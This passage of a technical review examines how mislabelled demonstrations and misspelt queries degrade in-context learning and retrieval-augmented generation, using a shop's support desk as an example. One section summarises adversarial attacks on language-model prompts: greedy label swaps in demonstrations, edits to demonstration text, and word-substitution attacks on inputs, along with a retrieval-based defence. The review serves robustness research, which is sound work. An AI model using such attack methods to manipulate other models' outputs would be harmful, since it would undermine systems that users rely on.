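| Error rate among similar messages | At least one of eight wrong | At least three wrong | At least four wrong |
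|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 57% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 94% | 45% | 19% |

### How similarity search concentrates errors

BM25 and embedding search compare the text of messages and ignore their labels, so neither inherently favours mislabelled examples. But employees often misfile similar messages in the same way, and a search that finds one is likely to find the others, so errors are concentrated in certain prompts.

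Suppose the store holds 5,000 messages, of which 500 have the wrong category. Errors affect 300 of the 1,000 messages about double charges (30%) and 200 of the other 4,000 (5%). If new messages arrive in the same proportions, 46% of prompts contain a wrong label, compared with 57% when errors are evenly spread. But the share of prompts in which at least half of the labels are wrong rises from 0.5% to 3.9%, and nearly all of these prompts concern double charges. The error rate of the whole store is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The shop would learn more by rechecking the messages that its search returns.

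Demonstrations similar to the input also seem to influence the model more. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a side experiment on classification with GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021. Wrong labels barely lowered its accuracy when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but lowered it significantly when a retriever picked the most similar ones. On film reviews, the researchers flipped labels at random, so the retriever could not have found more errors than random selection would, and the errors it did find must have done more damage.

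In the earlier toy calculation, each demonstration had a weight of 0.4, and a model without a prior gave the right answer a probability of 91.7% when one of the eight labels was wrong. If the wrong label belongs to the most similar message, and that message has a weight of 2 instead of 0.4, the probability falls to 69.0%.

### Random errors in classification

Kang, Song and colleagues measured accuracy at several label error rates in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024). They replaced a share of the labels in a pool with other labels chosen at random, then retrieved ten demonstrations for each test item. The table gives accuracy in percent when the retriever picked the examples whose BERT embeddings were most similar to the test item's.

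| Model | Task | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Paraphrases (2 labels) | 70.3 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Film reviews (5 labels) | 49.8 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hate speech (2 labels) | 71.4 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Paraphrases (2 labels) | 72.3 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
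| Mistral 7B | Film reviews (5 labels) | 47.7 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Hate speech (2 labels) | 74.6 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 57.5 |

The average loss is 1.4 points when 10% of the labels are wrong, 3.0 points at 20% and 11.8 points at 50%. The loss is therefore modest for a store with occasional, scattered errors. GPT-Neo, a smaller and older model, lost more: 4.9 points on paraphrases when 10% of the labels were wrong.

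A system can lose little accuracy when labels are wrong and still perform poorly. With EPR, a retriever trained to find examples that help a language model, Llama 2 7B lost only 6.6 points on hate speech when half of the labels were wrong, compared with 15.6 in the table. But EPR mostly retrieved harmless tweets, and accuracy was only 59.5% before the researchers added errors.

Retrieval can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. In Song, Li and Xu (2026), *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Llama 3.2 1B scored 89.7% on two-label film reviews without demonstrations and 58.8% with the four most similar ones. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 90.3% in the same test. A developer who sees accuracy fall after adding retrieval therefore needs to test with correct labels before attributing the drop to errors in the pool.

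Kang and colleagues spread their errors evenly over the store. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) also flips the labels of randomly selected examples. Such tests probably understate the harm to the messages that employees most often confuse. For double charges, the error rate in the examples the model receives may be closer to the 30% and 50% columns than to the 10% column.

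### Wrong answers in text generation

If the support desk also retrieved past replies to help draft new ones, a bad example would contain a wrong free-text answer instead of a wrong category. Gao and colleagues tested such examples on six tasks: two sets of general-knowledge questions, two reading comprehension tests and two tasks in which the model turns a request into code. They mainly used the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

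The study introduced two kinds of error into the stored answers. Unrelated answers came from a different task, so a general-knowledge question might be paired with a line of code. Plausible answers, written by GPT-4, were wrong but fitted the question. In one example, the stored question asked for the smallest unit of an organ, and the correct answer was "cells". The test question asked for the smallest unit of all living things, which is also the cell. Llama repeated the stored answer both when it was "Earth" and when it was "tissues".

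The table gives scores averaged over the six tasks.

| Demonstrations | No errors | 20% plausible errors | 60% plausible errors | 20% unrelated errors | 60% unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9 | 33.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 | 14.4 |
| Most similar | 42.6 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 15.4 |

Unrelated answers did far more harm than plausible ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that a plausible answer still helps the model recognise the task. It also has the right form, whereas an unrelated answer, such as a line of code, misleads the model about what kind of answer to give. Employees' errors are more likely to resemble the plausible answers, which lowered performance by about 3 points at an error rate of 20%.

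The paper's conclusion that errors neutralise the advantage of better selection methods holds for unrelated errors at high rates, which shrink the lead of similar demonstrations over random ones from 6.7 points to 1. With 20% plausible errors, however, similar demonstrations still lead by 5.7 points. A shop with a few plausible mistakes in its example pool would therefore lose most of the benefit of retrieval by switching to random examples.

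When the store contained errors, Llama generally scored lower with eight demonstrations than with two, although more demonstrations had helped when the answers were correct. At an error rate of 10%, going from 4 to 16 demonstrations raises the chance of at least one wrong label from 34% to 81%. The benefit of adding demonstrations can also be small. In Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, going from 4 to 16 demonstrations raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions only from 64.2% to 66.5%.

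### Errors chosen by an attacker

Yu and colleagues studied adversarial errors by searching for changes to the prompt that would make a model fail. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Their six datasets covered film reviews, product reviews, question types and natural language inference.

They compared three prompting methods, each with eight demonstrations. Plain prompting used randomly chosen demonstrations, while retrieval used the most similar training examples according to BM25, SBERT or Instructor. The remaining method, kNN-ICL, mixes the model's prediction with the labels of stored examples:

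score(y) = 0.8 · p(y | P) + 0.2 · share of the nearest stored examples that have label y

For kNN-ICL, an example is near if the model gave it similar output probabilities, whatever its wording.

The researchers ran seven attacks and defined attack success rate as the relative drop in accuracy. The table shows this rate in percent, averaged over the six datasets, with the range across the three retrievers.

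| Attack | What it changes | Plain | kNN-ICL | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | New input: typos and similar words | 53.6 | 52.7 | 49.6–50.1 |
| TextFooler | New input: words with similar meanings | 55.6 | 53.1 | 51.5–52.4 |
| BERT-Attack | New input: replacement words suggested by BERT | 67.7 | 63.9 | 59.8–63.5 |
| AdvICL | Text of the demonstrations | 24.1 | 77.2 | 27.7–31.5 |
| Label swap | Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8 | 65.2 | 88.9–91.2 |
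| Label swap with fixed counts | Labels, keeping the number of each the same | 59.8 | 61.4 | 53.0–56.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Half of the stored examples, replaced with news sentences | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.8–6.4 |

Retrieval helped against all three attacks on the new input. With Instructor, their average success rate was 4.87 points lower than with plain prompting. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the similar demonstrations, which give the model relevant evidence when the new input is misleading. Even with retrieval, the attacks reduced accuracy by more than half from its clean level.

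The researchers also report that retrieval makes a model more vulnerable to attacks on its demonstrations, because the model relies on them too heavily. Their results support this for edits to the demonstrations' text, where retrieval raised the attack success rate by 4 to 7 points. The support is weak for the unrestricted label swap, and retrieval did better than plain prompting when the label counts were fixed. Across the three attacks on demonstrations, the average success rate was 57.6% for plain prompting, 57.1% for BM25, 59.1% for SBERT and 58.8% for Instructor, so the general claim does not hold for BM25.

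Even with fixed counts, where the result was better, all three retrievers beat plain prompting on three datasets and lost to it on the other three. On one of the inference datasets, retrieval raised the attack's success rate from 43.8% to between 63.6% and 69.7%. On question types, it lowered the rate from 40.6% to 10% or less. Much of that fall may be due to the rule that the attack must keep the label counts fixed. A retriever tends to return questions of the same type, and if all eight have the same label, the attacker cannot change any label without changing the counts.

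These rates are much higher than ordinary mistakes would produce. The label swap first replaces each label with a meaningless word to find out which labels affect the answer most. Starting with the most influential, it then changes one label at a time, keeping each change that makes the right answer less probable, until the model fails or the attack reaches its limit. An employee who misfiles a complaint isn't choosing the most damaging error, because they don't know the next customer's message or the model's probabilities.

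People struggled with swapped labels too. Yu and colleagues gave students 100 inference items and told them to answer only from the prompt. The students got 63% right after the unrestricted swap and 75% after the one with fixed counts. The paper compares these figures with 88% on unaltered prompts, but the 88% seems to be the model's accuracy, so it is unclear how much the swaps lowered the students' accuracy.

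Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the label swap than base models. Attacks found on Llama 2 7B had a success rate about 6% lower on average against the 70B model than against the 13B one.

### Adding altered examples to the store

Yu and colleagues also used retrieval as a defence. Their method, DARD, needs no training. It runs the three attacks on stored examples in advance, keeps the altered texts that fooled the model, and adds them to the store with their correct labels. When an altered input arrives, the retriever can find a demonstration with similar alterations and the correct label. DARD allows at most one version of each example in a prompt, because without this limit the retriever filled the prompt with versions of the same text, which lowered both accuracy and robustness.

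The researchers tested DARD on RTE, one of the inference datasets. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the three attacks on new inputs.

| Retriever | Without DARD | With DARD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1 | 63.0 |
| SBERT | 88.2 | 58.5 |
| Instructor | 82.5 | 71.7 |

The paper's main figure, a 15-point reduction, compares SBERT with DARD to BM25 without DARD. When the retriever is the same with and without DARD, the reductions are 11, 30 and 11 points. Adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on altered examples, reached 60.5% and had the highest clean accuracy, 77.2%, compared with 71 to 74% for DARD.

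The test favoured the defence in two ways. The researchers altered the stored examples most similar to the test items, and they used the same three attacks on both. The defence might work less well against other kinds of error. The support desk could apply the same method by adding misspelt copies of past messages with their correct categories. This could help with "chraged" and "refnud", but it would not fix the misfiled complaint, and copying a mislabelled message would also copy its wrong label.

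### Comparing each example with its neighbours

Gao and colleagues' remedy, local perplexity ranking, tries to replace wrong examples before they reach the prompt. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text probable. For an example z of n tokens, input and answer together, it is:

perplexity(z) = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) ]

Wrong answers tend to raise perplexity because they fit the input badly, but a difficult question with a right answer can have a higher perplexity than an easy question with a wrong one. Across a whole dataset, the researchers found that the difference in perplexity between correct and incorrect examples was too small to tell them apart, so they compared each example only with similar ones, which should be about equally difficult.

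Suppose the search has returned the misfiled complaint. The method finds its four nearest neighbours in the store and calculates the perplexity of all five examples. Say it is 14.1 for the misfiled complaint and 11.6, 12.0, 12.7 and 13.5 for the others. The method ranks them from lowest to highest and divides each rank by five. With the usual threshold of 50%, it rejects any example that scores 0.5 or more. The misfiled complaint ranks last and scores 1, so the method replaces it with the nearest neighbour that passes. It then repeats the procedure for the other retrieved messages.

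If positions count from one, only the two examples with the lowest perplexity pass. In a store without errors, where the order depends mostly on wording, the method would unnecessarily replace about three in five retrieved examples. This does little harm because the replacements are also similar. When all the answers were correct, the average score for the most similar demonstrations fell only from 42.6 to 42.2.

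With errors in the store, the method recovered part of the loss:

| Errors in the store | Score without ranking | Score with ranking | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% plausible | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40% |
| 60% plausible | 30.1 | 34.2 | 33% |
| 20% unrelated | 33.8 | 40.1 | 71% |
| 60% unrelated | 15.4 | 26.9 | 42% |

The paper's largest gain, 18.75 points on science questions, comes from a pool with 60% unrelated errors. The gains are much smaller for plausible errors, which are harder to detect because they fit the question.

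A simpler alternative is to take the examples with the lowest perplexity from 100 candidates. On the four question-answering tasks, this took about five times as long and scored lower when the store had few or no errors. It did better with 60% unrelated errors, where many of an example's neighbours are also wrong.

Local ranking assumes that most of the neighbours are correct. At an error rate of 10%, the chance that at least three of five examples are wrong is 0.9%, but at 30% it is 16%. When Gao and colleagues raised the share of unrelated errors from 60% to 90%, the gain for similar demonstrations fell from 10.0 points to 0.9. The same problem can arise in one part of a store that is mostly correct. If employees consistently file double subscription payments under "billing question", a correctly filed one will look like an error.

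How well the method works also depends on which model calculates the perplexity. With 60% unrelated errors, it raised the score of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, by 5.2 points, but it raised the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter version by only 0.5.

For the support desk, perplexity might be a weak signal of a wrong category because the category is so short. Suppose a stored message and its category together have 40 tokens, and the wrong category is ten times less probable than the right one. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it rises by a factor of only 10^(1/40), or about 6%. Ordinary differences in wording could easily hide that. Local ranking improved accuracy on film reviews and news topics, but telling two billing categories apart may be harder. Measuring only the category's probability would avoid this averaging, but the published method uses the whole example.

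### Correcting and filtering labels

Kang and colleagues start from a small set of labels known to be correct, a tenth of the training data in their experiments. Their method, rectification, fine-tunes a version of GPT-2 to read ten retrieved demonstrations together and write a corrected list of labels. The language model performing the task then receives the same demonstrations with the new labels.

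Using a model to correct the demonstrations raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy, averaged over error rates from 0 to 50%, from 72.0% to 77.2% on paraphrases, from 47.2% to 49.5% on five-label film reviews and from 63.7% to 70.2% on hate speech. Results also varied less between runs. The correcting model did better when it saw all ten demonstrations together than in groups of two or five, apparently because it used the other examples as evidence.

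The corrected labels were not always more accurate than the ones they replaced. In a store with a 10% error rate, rectification raised the share of correct labels from 90% to 95.1% on hate speech and 90.3% on paraphrases, but lowered it to 67.3% on film reviews. GPT-Neo's accuracy on film reviews still rose from 33.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because the new labels were more consistent or because they passed on what the correcting model had learned from the clean data. More accurate answers therefore don't prove that the store has fewer errors, and it would be a mistake to write such corrections back into it without checking them.

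Filtering out suspect examples can reduce accuracy more than the errors do. Kang and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on the clean tenth and discarded every demonstration whose label it rated as improbable. On paraphrases, this lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% even when the store contained no errors. Replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions worked better, but usually not as well as rectification.

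The retriever can also take the label into account. Song and colleagues fetch the 20 examples most similar to the new input, then ask a decision model whether each one, shown with its label, would help to classify that input. The examples with the highest probability of "yes" become the demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, this raised average accuracy over five classification datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 points for two small models.

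Asking the decision model about 20 examples for every request is slow, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate its judgements. With four demonstrations, the better version of this network raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 84.0% to 85.8% and Qwen3.8-Flash from 85.6% to 86.6%. Both tests used 500 items per dataset, and gains this small need a larger test to confirm them.

These comparisons used the datasets' ordinary labels, so the gains may come from retrieving more relevant examples rather than fewer wrong ones. A decision model could well reject a complaint about a double payment that is labelled "billing question". But it could also reject a correctly labelled example whose label follows a rule specific to the shop, and the support desk's model needs such examples most.

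## Misspelt queries in systems that retrieve documents

Suppose the shop's model drafts replies from the help pages, and a customer asks, "How long does a refnud take?" The typo can cause problems at two stages. The search may return a page about delivery times, which leaves the model without the information it needs to answer. Or the search may find the refund policy, but the model may misread the question.

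### What a typo does to the search

In a keyword search, the damage depends on which word the customer misspells. A common version of the word weight in BM25, with N for the number of stored passages and n for the number that contain the word, is:

idf(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Suppose the shop has 1,000 passages, of which 400 contain "take", 200 contain "long" and 20 contain "refund". The weights are 0.92, 1.61 and 3.89. If each word occurs once in a passage of average length, its contribution to the score equals its weight. Leaving out "how", "does" and "a", which occur almost everywhere, the scores are:

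| Passage | Score with "refund" | Score with "refnud" |
|---|---|---|
| How long refunds take | 6.41 | 2.52 |
| How long deliveries take | 2.52 | 2.52 |

One typo removes 61% of the right passage's score and leaves it tied with the wrong passage, while a typo in "does" would have barely changed the scores.

Typos in the help pages matter less than typos in queries, because a page usually repeats its main words. If one of six uses of "refund" in the policy is misspelt, the word's contribution to the page's score falls by only about 3% (with the constant a at 1.2).

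In a dense search, the typo moves the embedding of the whole query, so the score of every passage can change. With q for the original embedding, δ for the shift, and d₁ and d₂ for the embeddings of the right and wrong passages, all documents having the same length, the right passage stays ahead as long as:

(q + δ) · (d₁ − d₂) > 0

Suppose the similarities before the typo were 0.82 for the correct page and 0.74 for the delivery page. If the typo shifts them to 0.76 and 0.77, the delivery page ranks first. The same shift would not change the order if the delivery page had started at 0.50, so a typo is most likely to change the top result of a dense search when the store contains many similar passages.

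### Keyword and dense retrievers compared

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested two dense retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, one of which also searched the titles. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires several passages, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedicine). The researchers misspelt 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, but left very common words unchanged. In a separate test, they used GPT-4o to add redundant information to the questions.

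The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of the relevant passages that appear among the first five results.

| Dataset | Retriever | Original | 10% typos | 25% typos | Redundant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 66.9 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 60.8 | 53.4 | 39.1 | 59.1 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 | 44.7 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 with titles | 58.0 | 50.6 | 37.4 | 47.2 |
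| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 58.6 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 52.1 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.6 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 with titles | 38.9 | 29.4 | 19.7 | 30.4 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| BioASQ | Contriever | 34.9 | 28.1 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 25.0 |
| BioASQ | BM25 with titles | 39.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 25.3 |

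Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword retrievers are more robust to typos and that dense retrievers are more robust to redundant text. The second conclusion is sound. On every dataset, both versions of BM25, a keyword retriever, lost a larger share of their recall to redundant text than either dense retriever did. This is probably because BM25 also raises the scores of passages that match only the redundant text.

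Whether BM25 or dense retrievers handle typos better depends on the dataset and on how the loss is measured. BM25 lost fewer points of recall than the dense retrievers on HotpotQA and Natural Questions but more on BioASQ. Relative to its recall with correct spelling, BM25 also lost more on Natural Questions, where it fell by 25 to 28% at a typo rate of 10%, compared with 22.5% for both dense retrievers. BM25 also started so low on that dataset that BGE with typos in a quarter of the words found nearly as many passages as plain BM25 did with correct spelling. Recall on misspelt queries is therefore a better basis for choosing a retriever than the size of the drop.

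Both dense retrievers in that test are BERT-type networks, and newer ones tolerate typos better. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that retrievers built from large language models resisted misspellings better than BERT-type ones, though they still had trouble when a query used synonyms. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. Similarly, *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) found that misspellings strongly affected the older dense retriever TAS-B but typically had less effect on recent ones, which still lost about 16 to 22% when synonyms replaced words. The table therefore probably overstates the losses for a shop that uses a current embedding model.

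### Telling a failed search from a misread question

The way to separate the two failures is to give the model the right passages with the misspelt question. Let A(question, passages) be the accuracy for a given combination, q and q̃ the correct and misspelt questions, and D and D̃ the passages that each one retrieves. Then:

total loss = [A(q, D) − A(q̃, D)] + [A(q̃, D) − A(q̃, D̃)]

The first bracket is the loss from misreading, and the second is the loss from the worse search. Suppose the shop's drafts are right 80% of the time with correct questions, 78% with misspelt questions and the original passages, and 63% when the misspelt question is also used for the search. Misreading then accounts for 2 points of the loss and the search for 15. A fourth test, which pairs the correct question with the passages found using the misspelt one, shows whether the two interact. If 66% of drafts are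 right in that test, the search accounts for 14 points and misreading for 3, which is nearly the same split.

*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, pairing the misspelt or correct question with passages retrieved using either version. The models did worst with the misspelt question and the passages it retrieved. Using the correct question for either retrieval or answering helped, and using it for both helped most, so typos harm both steps.

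Perçin and colleagues ran a simpler version with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the models answered from memory, typos lowered their scores a lot. When they received only correct passages, their scores mostly recovered, especially at a typo rate of 10%. One likely reason is that the passage contains the misspelt word in its correct form. This test is easier than a real search, however, because a model given no irrelevant passages can guess the answer without fully understanding the question.

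The correlations also suggest that typos affect answers more through retrieval than through the model's own reading. For Llama with BGE on Natural Questions, at a typo rate of 10%, the change in final answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the change in recall and 0.06 with the change in answers when the passages were correct. On BioASQ the figures were 0.21 and 0.04. None of these correlations is high, but for typos the change in recall was the better predictor on both datasets. For redundant or ambiguous questions on BioASQ, the change in answers with correct passages was the better predictor.

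In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 6,000 questions about financial, economic and policy reports. Their standard for a robust answer was strict. If a model could answer correctly without documents, it had to do so regardless of the passages it received. If it couldn't, it had to answer correctly when the passages contained the answer, and otherwise reply that the information was missing.

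GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 when the researchers altered the question and kept the right passage, 0.438 when they altered the passage, and 0.576 with passages from real searches. The model would have failed some of the questions in the first test even with correct spelling, so typos don't account for all of its wrong answers there. Changes to words did more harm than changes to characters or grammar, but the word changes included synonyms as well as typos.

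Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point of these systems, but they altered the documents by deleting the answer or by translating the passage into another language and back, not by adding typos. The low scores show that when the passage doesn't contain the answer, models often fail to use what they learned in training or to say that the answer is missing. This makes a failed search worse for the customer who asks about a "refnud", because the model may draft a confident reply from the delivery page.

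### How much misspelt queries cost

*QE-RAG* also measures the loss across six sets of questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, WebQuestions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Zhang and colleagues simulated three kinds of entry error, spelling, keyboard and visual, in a ratio of 3:1:1. Spelling errors came from a dictionary of misspellings. Keyboard errors replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and visual errors replaced a letter with one that looks similar, as handwriting recognition might. Each word in an affected query had a 30% chance of being selected, and each selected word had a 30% chance of having a character corrupted.

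The researchers corrupted 20% or 40% of the queries. The search returned three passages per question. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The table gives the average score over the six datasets and both models.

| Method | No queries misspelt | 20% misspelt | 40% misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 41.8 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
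| Asking the model to consider errors as it answers | 41.8 | 37.9 | 34.3* |
| Asking the model to correct the query first | 27.9 | 26.9 | 26.7* |
| Retriever trained on misspelt queries | 42.3 | 39.1 | 35.9* |
| Trained retriever and correction with documents | 42.3 | 40.2 | 37.5 |

The starred averages differ from the published ones, which are 35.1, 31.8 and 35.1 from top to bottom. Several of Qwen2's published results at 40% appear to be printed one row away from the method they belong to. If the table were correct, direct correction would work better with 40% of the queries misspelt than with none. Moving those results back to the right rows gives the starred averages.

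The score fell from 41.8 to 38.0 when a fifth of the queries were misspelt. If the whole loss fell on those queries, they lost an average of 3.8 / 0.2 = 19 points each, or about 45% of the normal score. The result with 40% misspelt gives nearly the same figure, 7.45 / 0.4 = 18.6. A test on mixed traffic hides most of this loss because the queries without errors raise the average.

Asking the model to consider possible errors while answering made no difference, since the search had already happened.

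### Two remedies on the search side

The first remedy in *QE-RAG* trains the retriever to find the right document from a misspelt query. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. With d⁺ for the document that belongs to the original query, d⁻ for other documents and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the training separates them, the loss for one misspelt query is:

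loss = −log { exp[sim(q̃, d⁺)/τ] / ( exp[sim(q̃, d⁺)/τ] + Σ exp[sim(q̃, d⁻)/τ] ) }

The training loss is small when the misspelt query is much closer to its matching document than to the others. Zhang and colleagues used this loss to train BGE on HotpotQA, with 20% of the queries corrupted, and compared it with BGE trained on the original questions.

The second remedy adds a correction step. The trained retriever fetches documents for the misspelt query, and a language model reads them and writes a corrected query. The system then uses the corrected query to search again and to answer the question. The documents help because they may contain the correct spelling of a rare name that the model doesn't know. The researchers fine-tuned the model for this step on 1,000 examples because a model given a question with documents tends to answer the question instead of correcting it.

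Training the retriever reduced the loss from misspelt queries by about 15%, measured against each method's own score on correct queries. Training and correction together reduced it by 43% when 20% of the queries were misspelt and by 35% when 40% were, with most of the benefit coming from correction. The gains carried over to datasets that neither component had trained on. On HotpotQA itself, however, Llama 3 scored slightly lower with the trained retriever than with the ordinary one (33.3 compared with 34.8 when 20% of the queries were misspelt).

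### When correction does harm

Correcting a query before the search helps both the retriever and the model, whereas a rewrite inside the model's reasoning comes too late for the search. But every correct query also passes through the corrector. With m for the share of misspelt queries, g for the average gain on those and h for the average harm to the others, correction pays only if:

m · g > (1 − m) · h

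Direct correction in *QE-RAG* lowered the score on correct queries by 13.9 points, or a third. Even if it had restored the full 19 points to every misspelt query, it would have raised the overall score only if more than 42% of queries were misspelt (13.9 / 32.9). Zhang and colleagues blame overcorrection, the tendency of models to replace unusual expressions with more common ones, but the loss is so large that the instructions to these small 2024 models may also have been poor. A current model would probably do less harm, but the shop would need to measure h on its own correct queries before switching correction on.

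Correctors are most likely to make mistakes with names, codes and rare terms. If a shop sells a bag called "Carrie", a corrector may change it to "carry" and lose the one word that identified the product. Perçin and colleagues mention that ordinary spellcheckers also often flag "agentic", a word that has only recently become common, and that checking every query takes extra computing time.

A prompt can reduce the risk by instructing the model to preserve technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms exactly, as one in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) does. That protects "Carrie", but a model that follows the instruction strictly will also preserve "Carire", and queries with misspelt names are the ones that most need correcting. Searching with both the original and the corrected query and combining the results would avoid relying on either alone, but it would require a second search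 and retrieve more irrelevant passages.

In *QE-RAG*, correcting queries with the help of retrieved documents did no measurable harm to queries that were already correct. The score on those was 42.3, the same as for the trained retriever without correction. But the questions were about subjects on Wikipedia, where the right spelling is usually somewhere in the document store. Help pages don't contain order numbers, so retrieved documents can't help the corrector decide whether a digit in one is wrong.

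### Models that write their own search queries

In adaptive retrieval, the model decides as it works whether to search and what to search for. It can write a clean query of its own, so it might seem less exposed to typos. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems. DRAGIN searches when the model's token probabilities indicate uncertainty, and Search-o1 lets the model write search queries as part of its reasoning.

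With Search-o1 and the BM25 retriever, the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 63.4% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA correctly, but only 50.6% when they contained spelling errors, a relative drop of 20%. The drop was similar with the Contriever retriever, from 59.2% to 45.8%. Ordinary typos should lower accuracy less, because these questions were heavily misspelt. One read, "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", with five words altered.

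In some tests, questions reworded by people lowered scores about as much as misspelt ones. QwQ-32B, using Contriever to retrieve documents, scored 43.4% on the reworded questions. The comparison is rough because these tests used only 100 questions per dataset, while the others used 500. The model could write its own queries, but this evidently didn't protect it from either kind of change.

Jang and colleagues describe two ways in which the search can fail. First, the model may skip a search that it needs, which happened in up to 9.4% of cases with spelling errors. Second, its queries may drift over successive searches. In one example, a person's version of a question about two film directors ended in "3,000 Yearst". The model spelt the title correctly in its first two searches, which were almost identical to those for the original question. But its fourth search was for a "korean movie director",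 and by then it no longer found the right documents. The person had also reworded the question, so the typo may not have been the cause.

Retrieval has more chances to fail when a question needs several searches. If each search succeeds 90% of the time, three in a row succeed 73% of the time, and if each succeeds 80% of the time, three in a row succeed 51% of the time. Across the human rewrites, queries that differed more from the originals missed the right documents more often, but the correlation was moderate (−0.35) and doesn't prove that the differences caused the misses.

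Changes in the number of searches are weaker evidence that typos cause problems. For QwQ-32B with Search-o1, spelling errors changed the number by 79% on average, but the other machine-made rewordings changed it by 78 to 88%, and some of those only turned a question into a request. Much of this change may be ordinary variation between runs. QwQ-32B dates from early 2025, and there seems to be no comparable test of a leading 2026 model.

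### Restricting the possible answers

Constrained decoding works at the other end of the system, where the model writes its answer. The software permits only certain tokens, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, subtract a penalty γ from the probability of every other token and add up the results over the steps of the answer:

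score of token i = Σ [pᵢ − γ · (1 − mᵢ)] / τ

Here mᵢ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and τ is a scaling constant. When the penalty γ is 1, a forbidden token can never score higher than a permitted one, because no probability exceeds 1. If the penalty is smaller, a forbidden token can still score highest when the model assigns it a high enough probability. This may be why Gemma 3 1B improved most sharply when the penalty reached 1.

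Noise in the form of an extra space after the word "Answer:" lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 62.1% to 34.3%, and Gemma 3 1B's from 43.0% to zero. Constrained decoding, together with a prompt that listed the permitted answers, raised the scores to 56.1% and just over 40%. The scoring required an exact match, and zero is far below what guessing would score on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that Gemma was writing its answers in the wrong form, not that it had stopped understanding the questions.

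The method could therefore stop the support desk's sorter from inventing a category such as "refund request", although categories of several tokens need a more complex version. It helps little when the model drafts a reply in free text, because the shop can't list the permitted answers in advance. It also can't correct the search. If "refnud" retrieves the delivery page and the model has to choose between "3 days" and "14 days", the constraint only ensures that it picks one of the two.
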